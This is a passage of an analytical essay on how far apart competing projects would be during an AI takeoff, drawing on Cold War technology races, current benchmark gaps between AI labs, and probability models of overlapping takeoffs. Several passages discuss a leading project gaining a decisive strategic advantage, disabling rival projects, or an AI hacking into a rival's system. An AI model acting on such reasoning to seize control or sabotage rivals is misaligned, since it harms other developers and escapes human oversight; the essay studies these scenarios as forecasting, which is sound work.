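The three short lags are hardly separate evidence. Sputnik went up on a modified R-7, and rockets derived from the R-7 have carried Soviet and Russian crews ever since. The Atlas was both the first American intercontinental missile and the rocket that put Glenn into orbit. A country with a large enough rocket could soon do all three, so one close race in rocketry appears in the table three times. If it were counted once, with a lag of four months, the four values would have a mean of about 37 months and a median of 42.5. The two bomb races were also linked, since a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off.

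The rocket race was close largely because both countries were already working hard on rockets when the first success came. The US Air Force gave the Atlas its highest development priority in May 1954. The first Atlas launched in June 1957, less than a month after the first R-7, and both flights failed.

The Soviet Union started serious work on the fission bomb much later than the United States. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, dates the major American commitment to September 1942. The Soviet program had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff when it revived in 1943, and the government scaled it up again immediately after Hiroshima, in August 1945. If the all-out Soviet effort began then, it started 35 months after the American one and succeeded 49 months after it did, so most of the lag already existed when the all-out effort began.

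With the hydrogen bomb, by contrast, nearly the whole lag came from the time it took Soviet scientists to think of the design. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam worked out the two-stage design in the spring of 1951. The first Soviet record of the same idea is a memo of January 1954 by Yakov Zel'dovich and Andrei Sakharov. The Americans then took about a year and a half to test a device, and the Soviets took 22 months. According to Wellerstein and Geist, spies' information about American thermonuclear work was of limited value, and the Soviet team found the idea on its own, probably by asking what could compress a Sloika harder than ordinary explosives.

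These differences are more useful for thinking about AI than an average of the six lags. If several AI projects are already working at full scale and following much the same plan, the rocket race is the better precedent and suggests a lag of months. If one project finds an important method that its rivals don't think of, the hydrogen bomb is the better precedent and suggests a lag of years, even between well-funded rivals with excellent scientists.

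### Silk, porcelain and secret mathematics

Bostrom also gives older examples to show that lags have narrowed as knowledge has spread faster. China had a monopoly on silk production for more than two thousand years. Revealing the technique, or exporting silkworms or their eggs, was punishable by death. The Romans paid high prices for the cloth and never learned how to make it. Around AD 300, according to a story that Bostrom thinks may be too good to be true, a Japanese expedition captured some eggs and four Chinese girls, and forced the girls to explain the craft. Byzantium began producing silk in 522. Chinese potters were making porcelain by about 600, but Europeans mastered it only in the eighteenth century, more than a thousand years later.

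Bostrom sees the same narrowing on a larger scale. Agriculture took thousands of years to spread over most of the globe, industry took hundreds, and information technology took decades. He cautions that these changes may not have been equally profound.

Most of these cases are evidence about isolation more than about competition. One of Bostrom's examples is the wheel. Wheeled vehicles existed in Europe and Mesopotamia by about 3500 BC and reached the Americas only after Columbus. But people there already had wheels on toys, and probably lacked the draft animals that would have made a cart worth building, so the lag of five thousand years had little to do with how hard the wheel was to invent. Silk is a little more relevant, because it shows that a producer can sell something abroad for centuries without revealing how to make it.

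The six modern races don't continue the trend either, since the most recent lag is also the longest. Still, if knowledge does keep spreading faster, Cold War lags would overstate those in a future AI race. Bostrom accepts that globalization and increased surveillance might shorten the typical lag.

His closest parallel to AI is public-key cryptography, a mathematical advance that lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. Academic researchers discovered two of its most important methods, Diffie–Hellman key exchange and RSA encryption, in 1976 and 1978, but cryptographers at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had secretly known both since the early 1970s. The lag was several years even though neither discovery needed a factory, a reactor or a rocket. The Soviet Union took roughly as long to arrive at the two-stage bomb, which supports the view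 that an idea alone can give a long lead.

The academics, however, did not know they were in a race. They had no demonstration to copy and no rival to fear, either of which might have made them faster. For years, the public record was also wrong about who had led. Anyone who dates technologies by publication will sometimes mistake the runner-up for the winner, especially when the winner has a strategic reason to keep quiet.

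### Whether the lag could shrink to nothing

Bostrom argues that the average lag between projects probably can't shrink below some limit unless they deliberately coordinate. He attributes this to luck, differences in talent, and the different approaches that competing projects may choose. If one approach works better, a project using another might need many months to switch, even if it could closely watch what the leader was doing.

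In the online discussion that KatjaGrace led in 2014, one participant doubted this, arguing that a rival who could watch closely enough to obtain the leader's code could simply run it. Another reader later answered that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach would lose, and that the code might depend on computing resources the rival did not have. Both reasons explain some delay, but neither clearly explains a delay of many months.

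More competitors would shorten the lag, but less than one might expect. If projects work independently and their finishing times follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the expected gap between the first and second to finish is 1.13 standard deviations with two projects, 0.67 with five, 0.54 with ten, and 0.36 with a hundred. With a standard deviation of two years, those gaps are about 27, 16, 13 and 9 months. Bostrom makes the same point without the figures, and thinks a hundred serious contenders very unlikely. He observes that many people can start a business designing T-shirts, but only a few firms in the world develop the next generation of graphics chips.

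The lag between the first two projects depends far more on the spread of finishing times than on the number of projects. If AI developers buy the same chips, hire from the same pool of researchers and read the same papers, the standard deviation might be three months instead of two years, and the expected gap between the first two of five would be two months. Bostrom gives good reasons to think that the average lag will stay above zero, but they do not establish that it will stay above several months. Any particular race could also be much closer than the average.

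### How far the cases resemble AI

Much of the time and money in the fission race went into construction. Ord reports that building facilities accounted for about two thirds of the American program's cost, and all of its scientific work for only 8 percent. A Soviet physicist who learned that reactors produce plutonium still needed uranium, a reactor and a chemical plant before he could make any. AI also requires expensive data centers, but these are general-purpose. A runner-up that already has enough computing power can adopt a new training method without first building a new kind of facility. This difference suggests that lags would be shorter in AI than in nuclear weapons.

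The 49-month Soviet lag, by contrast, already includes the effect of theft. One Soviet physicist estimated that the files on foreign atomic research held about 10,000 typed pages by the end of the war. Ord notes that historians often credit this spying with speeding up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, so without it the lag would have been five or six years instead of four. Treating 49 months as the lag between projects that work alone, and then subtracting time for similar espionage, would therefore count the theft twice. Only theft that is faster or more complete than the Soviet Union managed would justify a further reduction.

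The historical runners-up also saw the leader succeed. Ord regards the feasibility of an atomic bomb as one of the program's most important secrets, because governments were reluctant to spend huge sums on something that might never work. Hiroshima removed that doubt, and Sputnik had a similar effect on American caution about satellites. A project that completed its takeoff secretly in a few weeks would give its rivals no such signal in time to act. In that respect, the six lags may be too short for Bostrom's purpose.

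The United States and the Soviet Union fill the first two places in every row of Bostrom's table. Unlike most competitors, each could direct a large part of its economy toward a goal, and each feared the other. Other countries were far behind. Britain got the fission bomb seven years after the United States, and China, the third country to launch a person into space, did so 42 years after the Soviet Union. Ord expects future races to involve more companies, and perhaps open academic work, with less of the pressure of total war. More contenders of similar strength would tend to shorten the lag, but less urgency might lengthen it.

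Bostrom's choice of cases also matters. He wanted strategically important technologies. Their importance probably made the runners-up try harder but also made the leaders more secretive, so it is hard to tell which way this biases the lags. He also needed events that could be dated. In an endnote he mentions radar, which at least two countries were using within a couple of years of its introduction, and explains that exact figures in months are hard to find. A lag of up to two years would have fallen in or near the gap between the two clusters. That gap may therefore exist partly because he left out inventions that had no test or launch with a known date.

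The list also leaves out races in which nobody came second, so it understates how far ahead a leader can get. The United States landed people on the Moon in 1969, and no other country has done so. Adding that race to the other six would raise the median lag from 20 months to 36, and the mean would have no finite value.

Six overlapping cases can make a lag of months or years plausible, but they can't show how often the lag is shorter than, say, one year. A larger sample would help only if someone chose the technologies before looking at the lags, dated the same capability for both projects, and included cases in which no second project ever achieved it. Bostrom points to an extensive literature on patent races and arms races but says reviewing it is beyond his scope.

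He thinks that large software projects might be a closer match for AI than any of his six technologies, but admits that their lags are hard to measure, because developers release software in instalments and competing products often do different things. KatjaGrace listed the gaps between modern software projects, and what determines them, among the questions for further research. AI models are easier to compare in one respect, because many are scored on the same tests, so it is possible to date when each developer first reaches a given score.

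## How far apart AI developers are now

An AI developer's lag behind the leader can be measured by finding when the leader first passed the developer's current best benchmark score. The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3.7-Max on 19 May 2026. It scores 153.2 on an index kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The first American model to pass that score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, which scores 153.4, so Alibaba was six months behind when Qwen3.7-Max came out. A follower's lag then grows by a day every day until it releases a better model.

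The Epoch Capabilities Index combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score per model. Its units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Epoch AI found that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point corresponds to about 26 days of progress and small errors matter. The uncertainty range for a leading model usually spans about ten points, although an error that affects two models equally does not change the gap between them.

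### Open and Chinese models

Most published measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had been an average of 3.5 months behind the best closed models since January 2023, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. For part of 2024 there was no gap, because Meta's open Llama 3.1-405B scored about as well as the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

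In May 2026, Epoch AI repeated the exercise for the first five months of the year and found that open models lagged closed ones by four months. Epoch re-estimated the scores many times from resampled test results and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the re-estimates, so an open model that is probably worse can count as equal. If the open model must have the higher score, the lag rises to six months. Similarly, open models were 8 points behind on average, which is nearly seven months at 14 points a year.

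Chinese models have lagged further behind. In data from 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the best Chinese model was on average seven months behind the best American one, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The lag was longest at the beginning, when no Chinese model passed GPT-4 for 14 months after its release in March 2023. Open models as a whole were only three months behind, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open. This is partly because Meta, an American company, made many of the best open models until 2024, and partly because Epoch used a narrower margin for a tie, one point, in the Chinese comparison.

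Public tests probably make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis from spring 2026, covers 17 benchmarks, including eight private ones, whose owners try to keep the questions secret. For each benchmark, it measures the time between the first closed model passing a threshold score and the first open model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and R1, an open model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, passed them 4.3 months later, on 20 January 2025. By spring 2026 the lag was 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

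The most likely reason for the difference is that developers of open models train on the public questions or very similar material. Other factors may exaggerate the difference. Testers who want to protect their questions often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty setup there lowers the models' scores. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a private mathematics test, and has access to most of its problems, which could raise the scores of OpenAI's closed models.

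The threshold method can also give longer lags than Epoch's. When one new open model passes several thresholds at once, the method counts each separately, including any that closed models passed long before. Epoch compares the open model only with the most recent closed model it equals.

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, also distrusts the public scores. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026), he estimated that open models lag closed ones by about six months and expected the lag to stay between six and nine months. He had expected the gap to grow more obviously, because the top American labs have far more money, computing power and data. One reason it hasn't may be that open developers train their models on the output of closed ones.

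Tests of hacking skill give similar figures. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared GLM-5.2, the open model that had done best in its hacking tests, with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on narrow tasks and seven months behind on longer exercises. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, in October.

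It is unclear whether open models are catching up. The gap had narrowed on AISI's tests, which had measured it at 6 to 10 months for earlier models, but it had been growing on the 17 benchmarks since January 2025. Long tasks and private tests are probably the better guide to whether a model can do research. If so, open models are more likely to be 6 to 10 months behind than 3 or 4.

### The leading American labs

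L is the gap between the leading lab and its closest rival. Both are American, so none of these figures measures it. The Chinese lag would matter more if the American labs merged, or if their government made them work together. The dates on which new models took first place on Epoch's index give a way to estimate L. The table uses the scores as they stood in June 2026.

| Model in first place | Released | Score | Days until a higher score | First model from another lab to match it | Days until the match |
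|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.4 | 23 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 11 Dec 2025 | 154.7 | 56 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 5 Feb 2026 | 155.9 | 28 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 70 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 Mar 2026 | 157.9 | 49 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.3 | none by June | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic), 0.3 points short | 47 |

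The first four models each stayed in first place for three to eight weeks, consistent with the median of about seven weeks that Epoch AI found for the 17 leaders since GPT-4. But a model's time in first place differs from the lag between labs, because a lab can replace its own model at the top, as OpenAI did in March and again in April. OpenAI was in first place for about six months, from December until June, but Anthropic matched each of its records within twelve weeks. The median time to match a record in the table is eight weeks. A lab with a two-month lead can stay in front for years, as long as it improves as fast as its rivals.

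These lags are inexact because small differences in score can change them. GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 came out on the same day, 0.3 points apart, so the 70-day lag falls to zero if scores within one point count as equal. In the scores that Epoch AI used in May, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was ahead of GPT-5.3 Codex, which would make the lag 14 days. The last row is also nearly a tie. In June, the news site ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, but a later recalculation put Claude Fable 5 slightly behind.

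The ranking also depends on the index used. Gemini 3.1 Pro was behind Claude Opus 4.6 in Epoch's June scores, but in February it led by four points on an index of ten benchmarks from the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*.

On that second index, the lags in summer 2026 were even shorter. According to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), Claude Fable 5 took first place on 9 June with a four-point lead. A month later OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came within one point of it, and on 16 July Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, came within three. The leader had first passed Kimi K3's score 37 days earlier, which is a much shorter lag than usual for Chinese models. However, this is a single measurement, taken on the day of a strong release.

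The number of close competitors also grew, with six labs having a model above 50 points in mid-July, up from two in early June. GPT-5.6 Sol was ahead of Fable 5 on coding agents, by 80 points to 77, and coding is closer than a general average to the work that would drive a takeoff.

Ordinary users would hardly notice which AI developer was ahead. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) places Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI within 22 points of each other in March 2026, using ratings based on people's votes between models. The ratings work like those in chess, so a model with a 22-point lead would win about 53 percent of the votes against its rival. This gap in capability cannot be converted into a number of months, and voters may miss differences that would matter in research.

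Leads used to be longer. GPT-4 held first place on Epoch's index for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024, and no model since has held it for 100 days. Even a new method did not give OpenAI a lead that long. In September 2024, it introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek matched one of them, o1-preview, on several tests 4.3 months later. By comparison, the idea for the two-stage hydrogen bomb kept the United States ahead for three years. But OpenAI had released its reasoning models, which showed everyone that the method worked. A lab that kept such a method secret might stay ahead for longer.

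### Internal models

All these lags use release dates, but a takeoff would start inside a lab, possibly long before any release. Suppose the leader releases a model D₁ months after building it. The runner-up builds an equally good one L months after the leader did, and releases it D₂ months later. The lag that outsiders see is then

public lag = L + D₂ − D₁

If the leader waits four months before releasing a model and the runner-up waits one, a true lag of five months looks like two. If the runner-up waits longer than the leader, the public lag is longer than the true lag.

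Delays of this length do occur. OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until 16 April 2025. Its predecessor, o1, held first place for 98 days, longer than any model except GPT-4, but o3 already existed in some form for all but the first three of those days.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and gave it only to selected organizations so that they could secure their software. These partners were already using it before the announcement, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and Anthropic's staff were working with it in March. Everyone else got access to a model of the same class on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which passes some requests to a weaker model for safety.

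Anthropic reached this level 47 days after OpenAI, judging by release dates. But if Mythos Preview was already about as capable as Fable 5, Anthropic had reached that level at least three weeks before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro. OpenAI must also have had its model for some time before releasing it, so outsiders cannot tell which lab was ahead.

Epoch AI warns that its estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones may be too short, because the leading closed labs do not always release their most capable systems. It lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, from May 2026, as unreleased and gives it no score.

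The argument depends on the lag between the labs' internal systems at the start of a takeoff, which no public index measures. The delays for o3 and for Anthropic's restricted model were between two and four months. If the public lag between the top two labs is up to three months, and their delays differ by up to four months in either direction, the lag between their internal systems today could be as long as seven months, or the lab that seems to be second could already be ahead. Once a system could do most of a lab's research, the lab would also have more reason than now to keep it to itself.

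## How the conclusion changes with the length of the takeoff

Two AI takeoffs do not overlap if L is greater than T. Nobody can know T or L before a takeoff begins, so one can only estimate the probability of an overlap. A longer takeoff makes an overlap more likely, but how much more depends on which lags one considers typical.

### Counting the historical lags

The simplest estimate is the share of past lags that were longer than a given takeoff. Bostrom's six lags were 1, 4, 4, 36, 49 and 60 months.

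| Length of takeoff | Historical lags longer than the takeoff |
|---|---|
| Two weeks | 6 of 6 |
| Two months | 5 of 6 |
| Between 4 and 36 months | 3 of 6 |
| Between 36 and 49 months | 2 of 6 |
| Between 49 and 60 months | 1 of 6 |
| More than five years | 0 of 6 |

The counts match Bostrom's first-cut analysis for the shortest and longest takeoffs. In every case, a two-week takeoff would have ended before the runner-up started, but a takeoff of more than five years would not have done so in any of them.

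The middle of the table is much less informative. The share stays at one half as the takeoff grows from just over 4 months to almost 36, but only because no race on the list had a lag in that range. A runner-up would still gain something if the leader needed 35 months instead of five. Most current estimates of T fall in or near that range, so the historical record is least useful for the takeoffs that now look most likely.

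With all three date changes considered earlier, the lags become 4, 9, 10, 15, 49 and 60 months. Five of the six are longer than an eight-month takeoff, up from three, but only two are longer than an 18-month takeoff.

Even if the dates were certain, six cases would be weak evidence. If they were independent draws from a larger population of races, the usual 95 percent confidence interval would run from 12 to 88 percent for a result of three out of six, and from 54 to 100 percent for six out of six. The races were not independent, since three of them were part of one competition in rocketry. Bostrom's near certainty about very fast takeoffs is reasonable, but it rests mostly on the general observation that large, difficult projects seldom reach the same point within days of each other.

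### A simple probability model

A formula can replace the missing data, but the shape of the formula is an assumption. The model below is only an illustration, and nobody has shown that the lags between AI projects follow it.

Suppose that lags have an exponential distribution with mean M. This is the distribution that results if the runner-up has the same chance of reaching the human baseline in every month after the leader does, however long it has already been trying. Short lags are the most common, and a few are very long. The probability that L is greater than T is then

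P(no overlap) = exp(−T/M)

where exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. Only the ratio of T to M matters. If the takeoff is as long as the average lag, the chance of no overlap is 37 percent.

The table uses four values of M. The longest, 26 months, is the mean of Bostrom's lags. Seven months is a recent estimate of how far Chinese models trail the best American ones, and four months is a recent estimate of how far open models trail the best closed ones. One month is close to the shortest gaps between leading labs.

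| Mean lag (M) | T = two weeks | T = 6 months | T = 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 months | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 7 months | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| 4 months | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 1 month | 0.63 | 0.002 | near 0 |

If a takeoff lasts a year, the leader has a better than even chance of finishing before its rival starts with Cold War lags, but only a one in twenty chance with a mean lag of four months. The median time for another American lab to match a record on Epoch AI's index was about eight weeks. The median of an exponential distribution is 69 percent of its mean, so this implies a mean lag (M) of about 2.7 months. The leader's chance of finishing before its rival starts is then 84 percent for a two-week takeoff, 10 percent for six months and 1 percent for a year.

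If Bostrom's "almost certainly" means a probability of at least 95 percent, the formula limits T to about one twentieth of M. That limit is 40 days if M is 26 months, 11 days if it is seven months, six days if it is four months, and a day and a half if it is one month. The claim therefore holds for a takeoff of hours with any of these lags. For a takeoff of several weeks, which Bostrom also counts as fast, it holds only if the lags are like those of the Cold War.

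The exponential curve fits the six historical lags badly. With a mean of 26 months, it would put about 61 percent of lags between 4 and 36 months, but none of the six are in that range. It would put only 14 percent at four months or less, but half of the six are that short. As a result, the model gives 79 percent for a six-month takeoff, while the simple count gives 50 percent. Neither number is very reliable by itself. The differences between the rows are more informative, because replacing Cold War lags with the shortest current ones changes no overlap from likely to extremely unlikely. The model also holds M fixed, so it would overstate the chance of no overlap if the runner-up sped up during the leader's takeoff.

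### More than one rival

If there are several rivals, the leader must finish before the nearest one starts. Suppose there are n of them, all equally placed, and that each has its own independent lag with mean M. The leader avoids overlap only if every one of those lags exceeds T, so the probabilities multiply:

P(no overlap) = exp(−T/M) × … × exp(−T/M) = exp(−nT/M)

The nearest of n rivals has an expected lag of M/n, and a single rival with that mean lag would give the same result. If M is 26 months, the expected lag of the nearest of five rivals is about five months. The chance of no overlap in a six-month takeoff falls from 79 percent with one rival to 32 percent with five.

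Adding rivals shortens the expected gap between the leader and the next project far more under an exponential model than under the bell curve that Bostrom assumes. With a standard deviation of two years, the bell curve gives an expected gap of 27 months for two projects and 16 for five. An exponential model that starts from about the same gap for two projects gives less than seven months for five (a leader and four rivals). Finishing times in an exponential distribution are most crowded immediately behind the leader, so each new rival has a good chance of finishing soon after it. In a bell curve, the earliest finishing times are far apart, and adding projects tends to make the leader finish even earlier.

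Real AI projects fit neither assumption well, because their lags are not independent. Labs that buy the same chips and read the same papers will often get stuck on the same problems. If the leader has found a method that none of its rivals has thought of, five rivals may threaten its lead hardly more than one would. If the method leaks to all of them, they may all start within weeks.

M in this formula is the average lag of any one rival, but many published lags are already for the nearest rival. The eight-week median, for instance, measures the time until the first of several other labs matched the leader, so dividing it by the number of labs would count the competition twice. Dividing the Cold War mean makes more sense, since each of those races had only two serious contenders and a future race might have more.

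### When the length of the takeoff is uncertain

The table treats the takeoff length T as known. A forecaster who is unsure of it should average exp(−T/M) over the possible lengths, weighting each by its probability. Putting the average length into the formula gives too low an answer, because a takeoff shorter than average raises the chance of no overlap by more than a takeoff longer by the same amount lowers it.

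In December 2025, Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimated a 30 percent chance of getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year, and a 60 percent chance within three years. His estimates were higher than the 26 and 43 percent that the project's model gave with his settings, because he thought the model left out things that would speed up the later stages, such as AI designing and producing better hardware.

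Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the three possibilities are takeoffs of six months, two years and five years, with probabilities of 30, 30 and 40 percent. If M is seven months, the chance of no overlap is

0.30 × 0.42 + 0.30 × 0.03 + 0.40 × 0.0002 ≈ 0.14

Over nine tenths of that comes from the six-month case. Using only Lifland's median, which is somewhat more than two years, would have given about 2 percent. If M is 26 months, the same average gives 40 percent.

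Newer forecasts from the same model have shorter medians but very long tails. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) lists median takeoff lengths of 9 to 18 months, with 90th percentiles between 3.6 and 15.5 years. If M is seven months, a forecast with a median of one year and a 90th percentile of five years implies about a 27 percent chance of no overlap, assuming that the logarithm of T follows a bell curve. If the takeoff were certain to last one year, the chance would be 18 percent.

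These forecasts are only rough guides to Bostrom's T, but they show that the chance of no overlap depends mostly on the probability of a takeoff lasting a few months or less. That chance hardly changes if a slow takeoff would last fourteen years instead of four.

### How a leader can win despite overlap

The calculation so far suggests that with lags as short as today's, two takeoffs would probably overlap unless they lasted only weeks. Even if they overlap, the runner-up could still lose, as it does in an example Bostrom gives where the projects overlap for half of the leader's takeoff.

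In this example, the takeoff lasts twelve months and the leader is six months ahead. The leader takes nine months to get from the human baseline to the crossover point, and three more to reach strong superintelligence.

| Months after the leader reaches the human baseline | Leader | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human baseline | Six months short of the baseline |
| 6 | Three months short of the crossover | Human baseline |
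| 9 | Crossover | Three months into its takeoff |
| 12 | Strong superintelligence | Three months short of the crossover |
| 15 | Finished three months ago | Crossover |
| 18 | Finished six months ago | Strong superintelligence |

When the leader finishes, the runner-up has been in takeoff for six months but has progressed slowly. It faces three more slow months before its own system takes over most of the work. Bostrom thinks this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage and an opportunity to disable the competing projects and make its lead permanent.

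The example works because of the last three months. Let S be the time from the human baseline to the crossover, and F the time from the crossover to the end, so that T = S + F. The leader finishes at S + F, and the runner-up reaches its crossover at L + S. The leader therefore finishes before the runner-up's crossover if

S + F < L + S, or simply F < L

The length of the slow phase does not affect the leader's margin over the runner-up, because it delays both projects equally. If the slow phase lasted nine years instead of nine months, the two takeoffs would overlap for almost nine years, but the leader would still finish three months before the runner-up's crossover.

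This condition is much easier to meet than T < L. Five of Bostrom's six historical lags are longer than three months, but only three are longer than twelve. The exponential model gives the following probabilities for a takeoff like the one in his example.

| Mean lag (M) | Leader finishes before the runner-up starts (L > 12 months) | Leader finishes before the runner-up's crossover (L > 3 months) |
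|---|---|---|
| 26 months | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| 7 months | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| 4 months | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| 1 month | near 0 | 0.05 |

If the mean lag is four months, the two takeoffs will almost certainly overlap, but the leader has nearly an even chance of finishing while its rival is still in the slow phase.

A leader also needs time to use its advantage. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) points out that even an AI able to hack into a rival's system would need a while to gain full control of it. If acting against the runner-up takes time A, and the leader starts only once its takeoff is complete, the condition becomes F + A < L. In Bostrom's example, the leader has a six-month lead, which leaves it three months to act before the runner-up's crossover. If the lead were four months, it would have one month.

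The division into two phases is a simplification, because in a smoother takeoff no particular day separates the slow part from the fast one. If the crossover came before the human baseline, the whole takeoff would be in the fast phase, so F < L would be no easier to satisfy than T < L.

### Why a fixed lead can become a widening gap

Bostrom compares the two projects to cyclists climbing a steep hill, one some distance behind the other. When the front cyclist starts down the other side, the gap between them grows.

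Suppose the second cyclist is 30 seconds behind the first, and both climb at 3 meters per second and descend at 18. While both are climbing, they are 90 meters apart. When the second cyclist reaches the top, the first is 540 meters ahead, but the second is still 30 seconds behind.

For two AI projects on the same path, let C(t) be the capability a project has reached t months after it passes the human baseline. At that moment, the runner-up's capability is C(t − L), so the capability gap is

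G(t) = C(t) − C(t − L)

If progress is fairly steady over a period as long as the lead, L, the gap is roughly L times the current rate of progress. When progress becomes ten times as fast, the gap widens about tenfold, even though the lead in months stays the same.

Capability has no natural unit, so comparing the two systems as a ratio is often clearer. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) uses national economies to explain how exponential growth differs from faster growth. An American economy eight times the size of Britain's stays eight times as large if both grow exponentially at the same rate. If an economy's growth rate rises with its size, the ratio increases. A fixed lead in time therefore gives a growing ratio only when growth is faster than exponential.

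Growth is faster than exponential in Bostrom's 18-month example. The table compares two projects that follow that curve one month apart. It shows time in months from the leader's crossover and the capacity of both systems relative to their capacity at that point.

| Months after the leader's crossover | Leader's capacity | Runner-up's capacity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
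| 12 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 17 | 25 | 12 | 2.0 |
| 17.97 | 1,000 | 25 | 40 |

For most of the period, the two projects would look about even to an observer. The leader is 8 percent ahead after one month and only about 20 percent ahead after a year. In the last month its advantage grows from twofold to fortyfold, even though the runner-up has fallen no further behind in time.

A factor of forty depends on improvements feeding back into research without delay. If an improved system takes over the research once every three months, the gap still opens late, but the leader is only about five times as capable as the runner-up when it reaches a thousandfold gain.

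The timetable by Chan and colleagues gives a similar result with more realistic inputs. In it, software quality doubles nine times, with the first doubling taking 4.5 months and the last about two weeks. A runner-up two months behind, which is close to the recent median lag for the leading American labs, has completed only six doublings when the leader completes its ninth, so its software is one eighth as good as the leader's. At the start of the timetable, a two-month lead amounts to less than half a doubling.

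*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, models another version of the late gap, in which a follower starts six months behind. Capability runs from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed the leader takes 18 months to get from 0 to 1. The first half takes about 15 months and the second takes three, because computing power keeps growing and Gan assumes that AI research becomes ten times as productive along the way.

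If a follower moved along the same curve as the leader, Gan's equation would put it about 0.06 behind at the start, 0.20 behind after a year, and 0.71 behind when the leader finished, with less than a third of the scale covered. The follower Gan describes does better because it also learns from the leader. The calculation shows what late acceleration would do but is no evidence that it will happen, because the 18 months and the tenfold rise are assumptions.

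The gap between the leader and its rivals may stay small early on. As KatjaGrace pointed out in the discussion of Bostrom's chapter, most improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast as the leader. Rivals can also use the outside chips, tools and ideas that the leader depends on. After the crossover, most of the improvement comes from a system that only the leader has.

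The calculations all assume that the two projects follow the same curve at different times. KatjaGrace noted that a large gap could also open because one project grows faster than the other for a while. The lag in months would then change too, and a lead measured before the takeoff would be a poor guide to the lead at the end.

### If the fast part comes early

A takeoff might speed up at first and then slow down. Systems could improve rapidly through easy changes to existing software, then have to wait for new data, experiments or chips. The lead would again be constant in months, but the gap in capability would widen at first and then narrow.

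Suppose capability runs from 0 at the human baseline to 100 at strong superintelligence, where each system stops improving. Two possible takeoffs each last twelve months. In the first, a project gains 10 points in the first nine months and 90 in the last three. In the second, it gains 90 points in the first three months and 10 in the last nine. In both cases, the runner-up is six months behind.

| Months after the leader reaches the human baseline | Fast late: leader | Fast late: runner-up | Fast early: leader | Fast early: runner-up |
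|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 | 0 | 93 | 0 |
| 9 | 10 | 3 | 97 | 90 |
| 12 | 100 | 7 | 100 | 93 |
| 15 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 97 |
| 18 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

T and L are the same in both cases, so comparing them predicts overlap in both. But when the leader finishes at month 12, it is 93 points ahead if the fast part came late and only 7 points ahead if it came early. The condition F < L distinguishes the two cases. In the takeoff that slows down, the final phase lasts nine months, longer than the six-month lead, so the runner-up is already in that phase when the leader finishes.

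Although its lead did not last, the early-fast leader was more than 90 points ahead between months 3 and 6, when its rival was still below the human baseline. The leader could have used that period to stop the runner-up, if a system at 90 points was capable of doing so and its owners realized how soon the gap would close. By month 9 the opportunity had almost gone. A fast phase shorter than the lag gives the leader a period of great superiority whenever it occurs. The timing of the fast phase determines how capable the leader is during that period and whether its superiority lasts until the end of the takeoff.

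A takeoff could slow down and give rivals time to start their own. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* argues that returns diminish, so a leader may hit a bottleneck and advance extremely slowly while others catch up. Ord points out that progress may level off well below the limits of intelligence, which would also let rivals catch up. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, some takeoffs last only months after AI has fully automated its own research, but others fizzle out and need more computing power to reach superintelligence. A leader whose takeoff fizzled out would have to wait for new chips while the runner-up made the gains the leader had already made.

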